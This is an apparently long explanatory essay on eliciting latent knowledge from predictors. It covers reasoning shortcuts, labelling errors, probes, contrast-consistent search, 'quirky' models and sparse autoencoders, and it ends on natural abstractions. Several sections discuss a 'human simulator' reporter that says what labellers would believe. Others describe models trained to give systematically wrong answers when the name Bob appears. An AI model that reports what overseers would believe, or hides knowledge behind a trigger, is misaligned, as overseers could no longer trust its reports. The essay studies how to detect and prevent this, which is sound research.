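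A single label can settle how the network reads many images because the XOR labels link them. Once one image's bit is known, the XOR label fixes the bit in any image paired with it, then the bits in the images paired with those, and so on. But if some bits are in pencil and others in ink, and the two kinds never appear in the same pair, the network could read the ink correctly and swap 0 and 1 in the pencil. Two separate groups of images allow 2^2 = 4 readings that fit every XOR label, so each group needs a label of its own. Similarly, if all the concept labels for the vault came from daytime footage, and nothing in training linked day to night, u could be right by day and mean something else at night.

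### How many labels larger tasks need

With ten digits, the number of labels needed depends on what the outputs already determine. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of two images whose digits add up to 10. Nine ordered pairs fit, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the sum alone cannot distinguish between them. The paper's remedy is one labelled image for each digit.

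Fewer labels can be enough in principle. If every training pair adds up to 10, the network must read 5 as 5, because 5 and 5 is one of the pairs. But it can read 1 as any digit from 1 to 9, as long as it reads 9 as the digit that completes the sum. The same goes for 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6. That makes 9^4 = 6,561 readings that get every sum right, and labels for 1, 2, 3 and 4 rule out all but the correct one. If the data also include pairs with a 0, which have sums other than 10, no concept labels are necessary. Two 0s add up to 0, so the network must read 0 as 0, and the sum of 0 and any other digit is then that digit.

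More generally, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as a set of sums that still holds when 1 and 2 are swapped. When a concept can take r values, each label has at most r possible answers, so a method needs at least log_r N labels to guarantee finding the intended reading among N. If the network reads every image of a symbol the same way, r labels are always enough, one for each symbol.

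Marconato and colleagues also analyse remedies that don't use concept labels. One is to train on a second task with the same concepts, such as the product of two digits as well as their sum. In the example with two bits, adding AND as a second output rules out the swap. Another is reconstruction, where the model must rebuild the image from its concepts. This forces different concepts to have different readings, but it doesn't rule out the swap, which also keeps them different. When the network reads both bits together, reconstruction reduces the 16 maps to 4. Predicting video similarly forces a predictor to keep distinctions that affect the picture, but doesn't determine what people should call them. In their experiments, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased data sets, and no remedy that worked widely.

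A trained network also has to recognise each concept in images it has never seen, which takes far more labels than the counting suggests. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) varied the share of 70,000 images that had concept labels. With 1% labelled (700 images), the model got an object's size right 88% of the time and its shape 71%. A harder rule that depended on colour and position could not be solved with 1% or 25% of the images labelled, but could be with 75%.

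By contrast, *Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) used no digit labels at all. It trains a network through a formal set of rules about the concepts. In three tasks with handwritten digits, the training data gave only indirect facts about the digits. The researchers also ran each task without some extra rules, chiefly the rule that every image shows exactly one of the ten digits.

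| Facts in the training data | Digits read correctly | Without the extra rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One image, with facts about whether its digit is even, odd, prime or composite | 48.1% | 21.7% |
| Two images, the second digit one higher, with facts about primes | 74.6% | 17.4% |
| Two images, the second digit two higher, with facts about parity and primes | 96.1% | 9.4% |

In the first task, nothing distinguishes 3, 5 and 7, which are all odd primes, or 4, 6 and 8, which are all even composites. A network that read each of these groups as a single digit and identified the other four digits perfectly would score 60%. In the second task, 0 follows 9, so a wrong reading that keeps the order must shift every digit by the same amount, and no such shift keeps all the primes prime. Mashkova and colleagues find no remaining shortcut in the second and third tasks, yet the network still misread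 a quarter of the digits in the second, so training can miss the correct reading even when the facts allow only one. The last column also shows how much accuracy depended on the extra rules. Without them, the same facts gave accuracy close to, or not far above, the 10% that guessing would give.

Another of their tests used synthetic pictures of pizzas. The training labels named the pizza, and the rules gave its toppings. On all four training pizzas, anchovies and olives came together, so a network could score well by treating them as a single topping. Most methods identified the toppings almost perfectly on familiar kinds of pizza, but on five new kinds that broke the pairing, MOOSE got 68% right. The diamond and its picture likewise always appear together in undisturbed footage.

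*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) says that when the labels fit several readings, a model should ideally give each one equal probability. Many models can't do this, because they assign a probability to each concept separately. In the XOR example, the ideal is a 50% chance that both bits are right and a 50% chance that both are swapped. If the model gives each bit a separate 50% chance of being 1, its XOR is right only half the time. To get the XOR right every time, it has to give one reading a probability of 100%. Engineers can partly get round this by training several networks and encouraging them to learn different readings. People can then collect more labels where the networks disagree.

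### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. Random labelling mistakes do no special harm, because no reporter can predict them. But a systematic mistake, such as taking glass for diamond whenever there is glare on the lens, favours the human simulator because it can copy the mistake.

The bird labels in Koh and colleagues' experiment are a real example of labels with a systematic pattern of their own. The original annotations were noisy, so the team took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were annotated as having black wings, every crow got that label. This removes random slips, but a network that looks at the wings is now marked wrong when it reports that a crow's wings are pale. A network that recognises the species and gives its usual wing colour is marked right, because it has learned the procedure that produced the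 labels.

Training can tolerate more labelling mistakes the more strongly it would otherwise favour the direct translator. In the invented figures used earlier to compare the two reporters, the translator for a predictor with 10,000 variables is 760,000 bits simpler than the human simulator. If the translator assigns each wrong label a probability of one in a million, each mistake reduces that advantage by about 20 bits, so 38,000 mistakes eliminate it. In a billion labels, that is one mistake in about 26,000.

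Christiano and colleagues consider a much stricter case, in which people want to collect a billion examples without a single error and so might need an error rate of one in a billion. Even at that rate, the chance that a billion labels are all correct is only 37%. They think such a rate may be achievable with enough care and paranoia, but that applying such care to every example could cost too much. Their remedies aim to reduce the number of mistakes that matter.

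The first is to penalise only confident errors. The trainers generate an alternative to each of the reporter's answers and penalise the original only if it is unambiguously worse, rather than training the reporter to reproduce people's answers. When glare makes people unsure, the translator therefore isn't penalised for answering "no". This doesn't work directly for probabilities, since one outcome isn't enough to establish that "10%" was unambiguously worse than "90%", but Christiano and colleagues suggest drawing many sample answers from the reporter instead. The rule removes the simulator's advantage but doesn't give the translator one, because both now have zero error.

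A second remedy is to train an AI critic to point out ways a label might be wrong. People may often become too unsure to answer, but that does no harm as long as enough confident cases remain. Christiano and colleagues expect finding these possible errors to be fairly easy for a system that can predict both what will happen and what people will conclude. A weak predictor may not be able to predict either, so the critic for a base step would probably have to be another, stronger model. People wouldn't have to trust that model's concepts, since they can judge each objection for themselves.

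People can also recheck the labels that matter most. If a few examples determine whether training produces the translator or the simulator, methods that estimate each example's influence on the reporter may find them. The trainers start from situations where the two reporters would disagree, trace which examples push the reporter towards the simulator's answers, and relabel or discard those examples. Relabelling seems safer, because a correct label on a rare case of tampering is also surprising, and discarding it would remove evidence against the simulator.

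The translator can also tolerate a higher rate of labeling errors if it needs fewer labels. If 10,000 examples are enough to train it, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this will be enough in the hardest cases, where the translator is complex compared with the predictor and may need a lot of data. A small first predictor should have a simpler translator, so its base step can probably tolerate more errors. Christiano and colleagues also report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw such errors as a central obstacle, was tentatively optimistic about overcoming them for the machine learning of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful AI.

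However careful the labellers are, a weak predictor will still make errors. When it does, the direct translator reports the predictor's mistake, and training penalises it for disagreeing with the correct label. Engineers could train the reporter only on situations that the predictor understands, but they would need a way to recognise those situations without relying on the reporter.

### Beyond the labelled cases

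Suppose all these remedies succeed and every label is correct. Marconato and colleagues' analysis gives an exact account of what the labels then contribute. If people label concept i in a set S of situations, the reading α has to satisfy one new condition:

α_i(g) = g_i for every g in S.

The condition doesn't apply to any situation outside S. If only two facts about the vault could vary, whether the diamond is in the room and whether it is on the screen, there would be four possible situations. If people label only the two where both facts are true or both are false, four meanings of u fit: "in the room", "on screen", "both" and "at least one". Adding a label from a minute with the lights off, when the diamond is in the room but not on the screen, leaves "in the room" and "at least one". Adding another from a case where the diamond is gone but a photograph over the lens keeps it on the screen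 leaves only "in the room". In a real vault many more facts can vary, so a few correct labels leave many meanings open.

Which of these the model learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to produce some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. Engineers can control part of this bias. Making the network process each bit separately reduced 16 readings to 2 without any concept labels. In the vault, engineers could compute u from only the scale and the heat probe, not the camera, so that u could not mean "diamond on screen". It could still mean "something heavy that conducts heat well is on the pedestal".

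Christiano and colleagues think a bias towards the intended reporter would put researchers in a very good position, even without a finished method for handling bad labels, because only a small fraction of the data would then support the simulator. But labels can't create that bias where it matters most. To separate "the diamond is in the room" from "the labellers would believe that the diamond is in the room", people need a correct label for a case where they are mistaken, and they can give one only if they discover the mistake.

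## Can interpretability show what a weaker predictor's variables represent?

The predictor's computation may reflect the theft even when everyone watching the video is mistaken about the diamond. If people could read that computation, they wouldn't need a label for the case. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks compute their outputs. Their methods range from finding a correlation between one variable and one property to explaining an entire network. Most experiments are on language models, which predict words instead of video. In these experiments, a weaker predictor is a smaller model, with fewer layers or parameters.

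### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a given input. To build one for "the diamond is in the room", engineers run the predictor on labelled videos, record the activations of one layer, and train the classifier to predict the labels from them. The predictor doesn't change. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights define a direction in activation space. People name that direction after the property they labelled, so they chose the name before looking inside the network.

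If activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. So a high score may show what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on two tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The first was to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For the second, the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

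| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task the three probes are almost equally accurate, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Judging layers by selectivity can also change which one looks more informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

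Control tasks assume that the network contains nothing that would help with the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its own type of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that a probe able to learn the random tags by itself should be able to do so with any network. Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline. Results can be very clear on simple artificial tasks. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were right at least 99.97% of the time, while similar probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing.

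A probe on a smaller predictor can memorise fewer labels. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can typically fit any labels for 4,097 examples, but one on 50 activations can do this for only 51. This helps people avoid mistaking memorised labels for something the predictor represents, but it doesn't help them choose between "the diamond is in the room" and "the diamond is on screen". A network might represent either property, so a probe for either could be highly selective.

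*Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) tested how much of a category comes from the labels and how much from the network by withholding most of the labels. A probe was trained only on whether each phrase named an entity, such as a person, place or date, and it sorted the phrases into as many as 32 classes of its own. With ELMo, people formed a clear class, but with BERT, a deeper model, the probe grouped them with countries and nationalities. With both models, it grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with words like "third" and separated them from larger numbers.

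The researchers named these classes afterwards by comparing them with human annotations. On BERT, the unlabelled classes matched the human categories with a score of 0.48 out of 1, while a probe trained on those categories scored 0.87. So training a probe on labels can recover a distinction that isn't among the network's most prominent ones. A probe for "diamond" could be accurate even if the predictor mostly classifies things in some other way.

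### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write two versions, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No".
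2. Run the language model on both and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This makes it harder for a probe to read off which word comes last.
4. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability p of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

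The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both versions, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for their bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on that model was 83.8% accurate, slightly higher than before.

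Human judgement is still used at the end to decide which side of the probe's division means "true", because the loss doesn't determine this. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and took the better one. They also describe how conjunctions could in principle settle the question without labels, since "A and B" can't be more probable than "A" alone.

More seriously, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve as low a CCS loss as one tracking truth. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature, such as an even number of letters, and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) is always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. A linear probe can't read most such features from the activations, so the proof doesn't establish which one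 CCS will find in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS then did no better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive, and many of its runs identified the random word perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also detected the word.

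They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, who thought each review either positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without stating her answers, and almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion on the questions that attitude affected. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failure to CCS's assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature is the model's knowledge. That feature may be something else.

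A probe that outputs Alice's opinion is close to a human simulator, and Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem with a model's simulations of other people's knowledge. A small predictor with no model of people would avoid this problem. It could still have the problem shown by the random words, because even a very small predictor has prominent features that are irrelevant to the question, such as whether the picture is bright.

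### Tests on "quirky" models

To measure how well probes do when a model's output is wrong, researchers need models that give wrong answers while still containing the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the name Alice was in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes if the name was Bob. For example, a model trained on addition problems accepts a sum as correct when the prompt names Bob and the sum's first digit is one too high.

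In the hardest test, the team trained probes only on easy questions with Alice's name and tried them on hard questions with Bob's. Alice's labels fit both a probe that tracks the correct answer and one that tracks what the model is about to output. The two differ only when Bob's name appears, much as the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people are fooled.

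Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a true example above a false one. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on Alice's answers to the hard questions scored 0.87. The table shows how much of that gap other probes closed.

| Probe | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Trained with labels on pairs of "true" and "false" versions | 75% |
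| Trained with labels on single prompts | 68% |
| CCS, on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, on all questions | 15% |

When difficulty wasn't restricted, the best probe closed 89% of the gap. So training on easy cases tended to produce the reading people wanted, even though the labels didn't require it. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes copied the output.

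This is probably the most encouraging evidence for reading a predictor with probes, but the setting was favourable. The models had learned from ordinary text before the researchers added Bob's mistakes, and most of the experiments changed the models only slightly to add them. With one model and a mixture of prompt wordings, CCS closed none of the gap, though the best labelled probe still closed 83%. The researchers also knew all the answers, so they could see which layers and methods worked. People with a vault could not check this in the cases that fool them.

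Mallen and colleagues also tried an alarm that records the usual pattern of probe outputs across all the layers on Alice's easy questions and flags unusual patterns. It rated one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. A similar alarm in the vault could warn people that a video is unlike the ones they have checked, without any claim about what u means.

### Features found first and named later

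A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order of a probe by producing a list of features before anyone decides what they represent. The reason for using one is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and using only a few at a time. An SAE tries to recover the directions. It approximates each activation vector x as

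x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + z_m d_m,

where the d's are learned directions and the z's say how strongly each is present. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the size of the z's, so that most of them are zero. An SAE for one layer of a model with two billion parameters may have 73,728 features, of which a few hundred at most are active at once.

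Nobody can name that many features by hand. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A program collects passages of text in which a feature is active, and a language model writes a short explanation of what they have in common. To score the explanation, a language model uses it to pick out the words or passages that activate the feature. The language model names features from examples, as a person would, so it could make the same mistake about a feature for "diamond on screen".

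#### Different runs, different features

If SAEs found the network's real variables, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a match as shared if the features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for reading the feature and for writing it. In the language model Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. In Pythia 160M, which is about 50 times smaller, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%. When nine SAEs were trained on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

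Many of the unshared features had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest match in the second SAE responded to fragments of words. So an explanation can be accurate even if another run would never have produced the feature. The overlap was greater for smaller models, smaller SAEs and an older SAE design, so weakness helps somewhat, but it doesn't bring the overlap close to 100% in the models above.

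Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a less pessimistic interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that features which reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable features matter little individually, but together they reflect subspaces that do reappear. For instance, if two features span a plane, one SAE may describe it with axes pointing north and east, and another with axes pointing north-east and south-east. People could be confident that the plane is related to the diamond without having a good reason to name either axis "the diamond is in the room".

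Better performance doesn't necessarily solve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can work well without learning reproducible features.

#### Names for random networks

Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, so the networks had learned nothing, then trained SAEs on them and generated explanations as usual. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well as those for the trained models. When the researchers gave each word a new random input every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance, so the scoring method doesn't give high scores to everything.

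It may have mostly measured the text. A random network still receives the same input each time a given word appears, and the features Heap and colleagues found in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. A random predictor for the vault might similarly have a feature that responds to a bright patch in the middle of the picture, and someone might name that feature "diamond".

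This check is more useful on small models. Heap and colleagues found a larger difference between trained and random networks in small models, such as one with 70 million parameters, than in one with 6.9 billion. They also cite work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A vault may be more like a chessboard than like ordinary text, because its important facts aren't separate words in the input.

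Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead made parts of the SAE random and left the network unchanged. In one version, the directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These restricted SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features identified known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did just as well at editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

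In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, even though they found only the common features. If tampering with a vault is rare, the variables that distinguish a diamond from a picture of one would be among those an SAE is most likely to miss.

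### Swapping activations

Activation patching can show that a predictor uses a variable, which probes and SAEs can't do because they only find correlations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

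For the vault, engineers could take u from the predictor's run on a video with the diamond present and put it into a run on a video where the diamond is gone. If the predicted scale reading rises, that is evidence that u plays a causal role in the prediction. Choosing the videos still involves human judgement. If they differ in both whether the diamond is there and whether it is on screen, the swap changes both facts, and people have to decide which one to name u after.

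Patching a single direction v is more delicate than replacing a whole component. Let p_A and p_B be the amounts of v in the activations from runs A and B. Patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation in B + (p_A − p_B)v.

Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change the output in the expected way even if the network doesn't normally use v. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the diamond is in the room and −1 if it isn't, but no later computation depends on this number. The second is always 0, but if it were positive, it would raise the scale reading that the network forecasts. The activation is therefore (1, 0) with the diamond and (−1, 0) without it.

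If we now patch from the first case into the second along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference p_A − p_B is √2, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is now positive, and the predictor forecasts a higher scale reading, as if someone had put the diamond back. But in normal operation neither number affects the forecast. The diagonal passes the test because it combines the first number, which tracks the diamond but has no effect on the forecast, with the second, which can affect the forecast but never tracks the diamond.

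The team found a similar direction in a real language model, on a task where the model must predict which of two people a sentence will name next. The direction seemed to represent the order of the names, although it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the channel through which a model's layers pass results to one another. This second direction passed further tests, and they recommend patching in the residual stream. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and, as another precaution, looks for subspaces that share little information.

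*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the case for the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues consider an alternative explanation, that a layer contains two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out. They think it unlikely that this happens in every layer where their argument predicts a misleading direction.

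Finding no effect can also mislead. If engineers delete one direction and the forecasts stay the same, the network may still have the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* therefore argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information. Researchers can train a new probe on what remains to check whether the information is still there. In a small network, engineers can also follow every connection from u to the output, which would expose a trick like the diagonal at once.

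### More than one correct explanation

Causal abstraction extends patching from one variable to a whole explanation. People write a simple algorithm and propose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They swap the value of a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. A perfect score seems to show that the network carries out the algorithm.

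Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one explanation can get a perfect score. They used networks small enough to try every candidate, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two bits. There are several ways to do this:

| Bits | "At least one is 1" | "Both are 1" | "Only the first is 1" | "Only the second is 1" | XOR |
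| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |

One algorithm could use the first pair of variables and output 1 when "at least one" holds and "both" doesn't. Another could use the second pair and output 1 when either holds. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their XOR network and found that each matched perfectly in more than one place. When they instead began by looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, they found many, each with several consistent interpretations.

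The researchers discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation fits. If people only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. But it matters for naming the network's variables. If both algorithms in the table match a network perfectly, the network has a variable for "both are 1" according to one explanation but not the other. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a richer task might eliminate more of the rival explanations. Still, the explanation wasn't unique even at this small size, which let the researchers find the others.

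*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction is vacuous if the map can be anything, much as Newman said of structure in general. With flexible non-linear maps, it reports interchange accuracy above 80% in randomly initialised models. Researchers can avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. A network that stores it another way may have the right variable and still fail the test.

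### A network that people took apart

The strongest case for starting with a small predictor comes from networks whose whole algorithm researchers have worked out. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One of them had a single layer and learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17 (130 − 113).

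The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later it began to get the new ones right as well, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The algorithm it had learned by then goes as follows:

1. Turn each input into an angle on a circle, with ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network represents a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and b in the same way.
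2. Combine the two angles with rules from trigonometry, such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.
4. Repeat this for several values of k, add the scores and choose the answer with the highest total.

The last step is necessary because the best answers score almost the same under a single value of k. The table shows some scores for 60 + 70 at two illustrative values of k.

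| Answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 18 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.391 |
| 20 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.911 |
| 65 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.108 |

With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 18 is only 0.0015 behind the correct answer. With both values, the closest wrong answer is 20, which is 0.089 behind.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They found that the network first memorised examples, then built the general algorithm, and then removed the memorised parts. The algorithm developed gradually, although accuracy on new examples rose suddenly. Their account therefore explained this sudden rise as well as the finished network's answers.

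People still supplied the names "angle" and "rotation", which they could do because they already knew trigonometry. Their judgement was unusually safe because everyone agrees on what addition modulo 113 is, and a computer can check the proposed algorithm against the network on all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

Even then, the explanation of one network may be wrong for another. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compared networks trained on modular addition. According to the summary in *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), transformers arrange the numbers in circles and then apply one of two algorithms. The Clock algorithm multiplies sines and cosines, as in step 2 above, while the Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

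A clock face shows how the second one works. The point halfway between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the point halfway between 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. On a clock, 9 and 9 also add up to 6, and their midpoint is at 9, opposite 3 on the same line through the centre. So the line that the midpoint lies on gives the answer.

But the midpoint's distance from the centre varies. On a clock with a radius of 1, the distance is 1 for 9 and 9, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and 0.5 for 1 and 5. For 12 and 6 it is 0, so the midpoint can't be used to find the sum. (On a clock with an odd number of hours, such as 113, no two numbers are exactly opposite.) A researcher who saw the circle and labelled the next variable "the sum" would be right about a Clock network, but in a Pizza network that variable also depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

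Whether these are different algorithms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that one abstract algorithm covers them all. Finding out what a particular variable represents takes a more detailed description, which has to come from the network one intends to use rather than from another that does the same task equally well.

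Real vault footage comes with no formula for "diamond" and no complete list of inputs. Engineers could come closer to the modular-addition case by building a simulated vault with, say, 12 yes-or-no facts, including whether the diamond is inside, whether the lights are on and whether a photograph covers the lens. They could then test a small predictor on all 4,096 possible states, including hidden thefts. They would know what "the diamond is in the room" meant because they would have set that fact themselves. They would then have to find out whether a predictor trained on real footage has the same variable.

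## Are weaker predictors more likely to share human concepts?

If every competent predictor ended up with roughly the concepts people already have, people would have much less to verify. The best-known version of this hope is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, all the information that matters to distant parts of the world fits into a summary far shorter than a full description. For instance, to predict what a gearbox will do, we need the angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms. The second is that people's ordinary concepts are summaries of this kind, and the third is that a wide range of minds and machines learn much the same ones.

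*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, separates the hypothesis that learners converge on the same abstractions from one mathematical account that describes those abstractions as redundant information. That account could be wrong or too narrow even if the hypothesis is true.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. A latent is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly. It is natural over two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

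- **Mediation.** Given the latent Λ, the two parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the latent: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. A small sample from either end gives the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules at one end by studying those at the other. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets only the second condition. We can see it in any patch of the frame, but the patches also share other information, such as the lighting.

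In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but their models may contain quite different latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part holds because Bob's latent must account for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice's latent can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is part of what connects them. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each one alone.

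Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with each type equally likely, and someone flips it in two equal batches. Given the type, the batches are independent, so mediation is exact. Redundancy is approximate, because a coin that favors heads can still land mostly tails in one batch. Wentworth and Lorell measure this error as the bits of uncertainty about the latent, here the coin's type, that remain after seeing one batch. When mediation is exact, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most twice that uncertainty about the type.

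| Flips per batch | Chance that a batch's majority suggests the wrong type | Uncertainty about the type after one batch | Most uncertainty given Bob's latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.24 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.0017 bits | 0.0034 bits |

A yes-or-no fact has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing when each batch is a single flip. With batches of 25 flips, anyone who predicts both batches correctly and can account for their similarity has a latent that almost completely determines the type of coin.

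That is a strong result, but "a function of Bob's latent" may be as complicated as a search through 300 million nodes. Wentworth and Lorell add that the agents still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents.

### Does a weak predictor meet the conditions?

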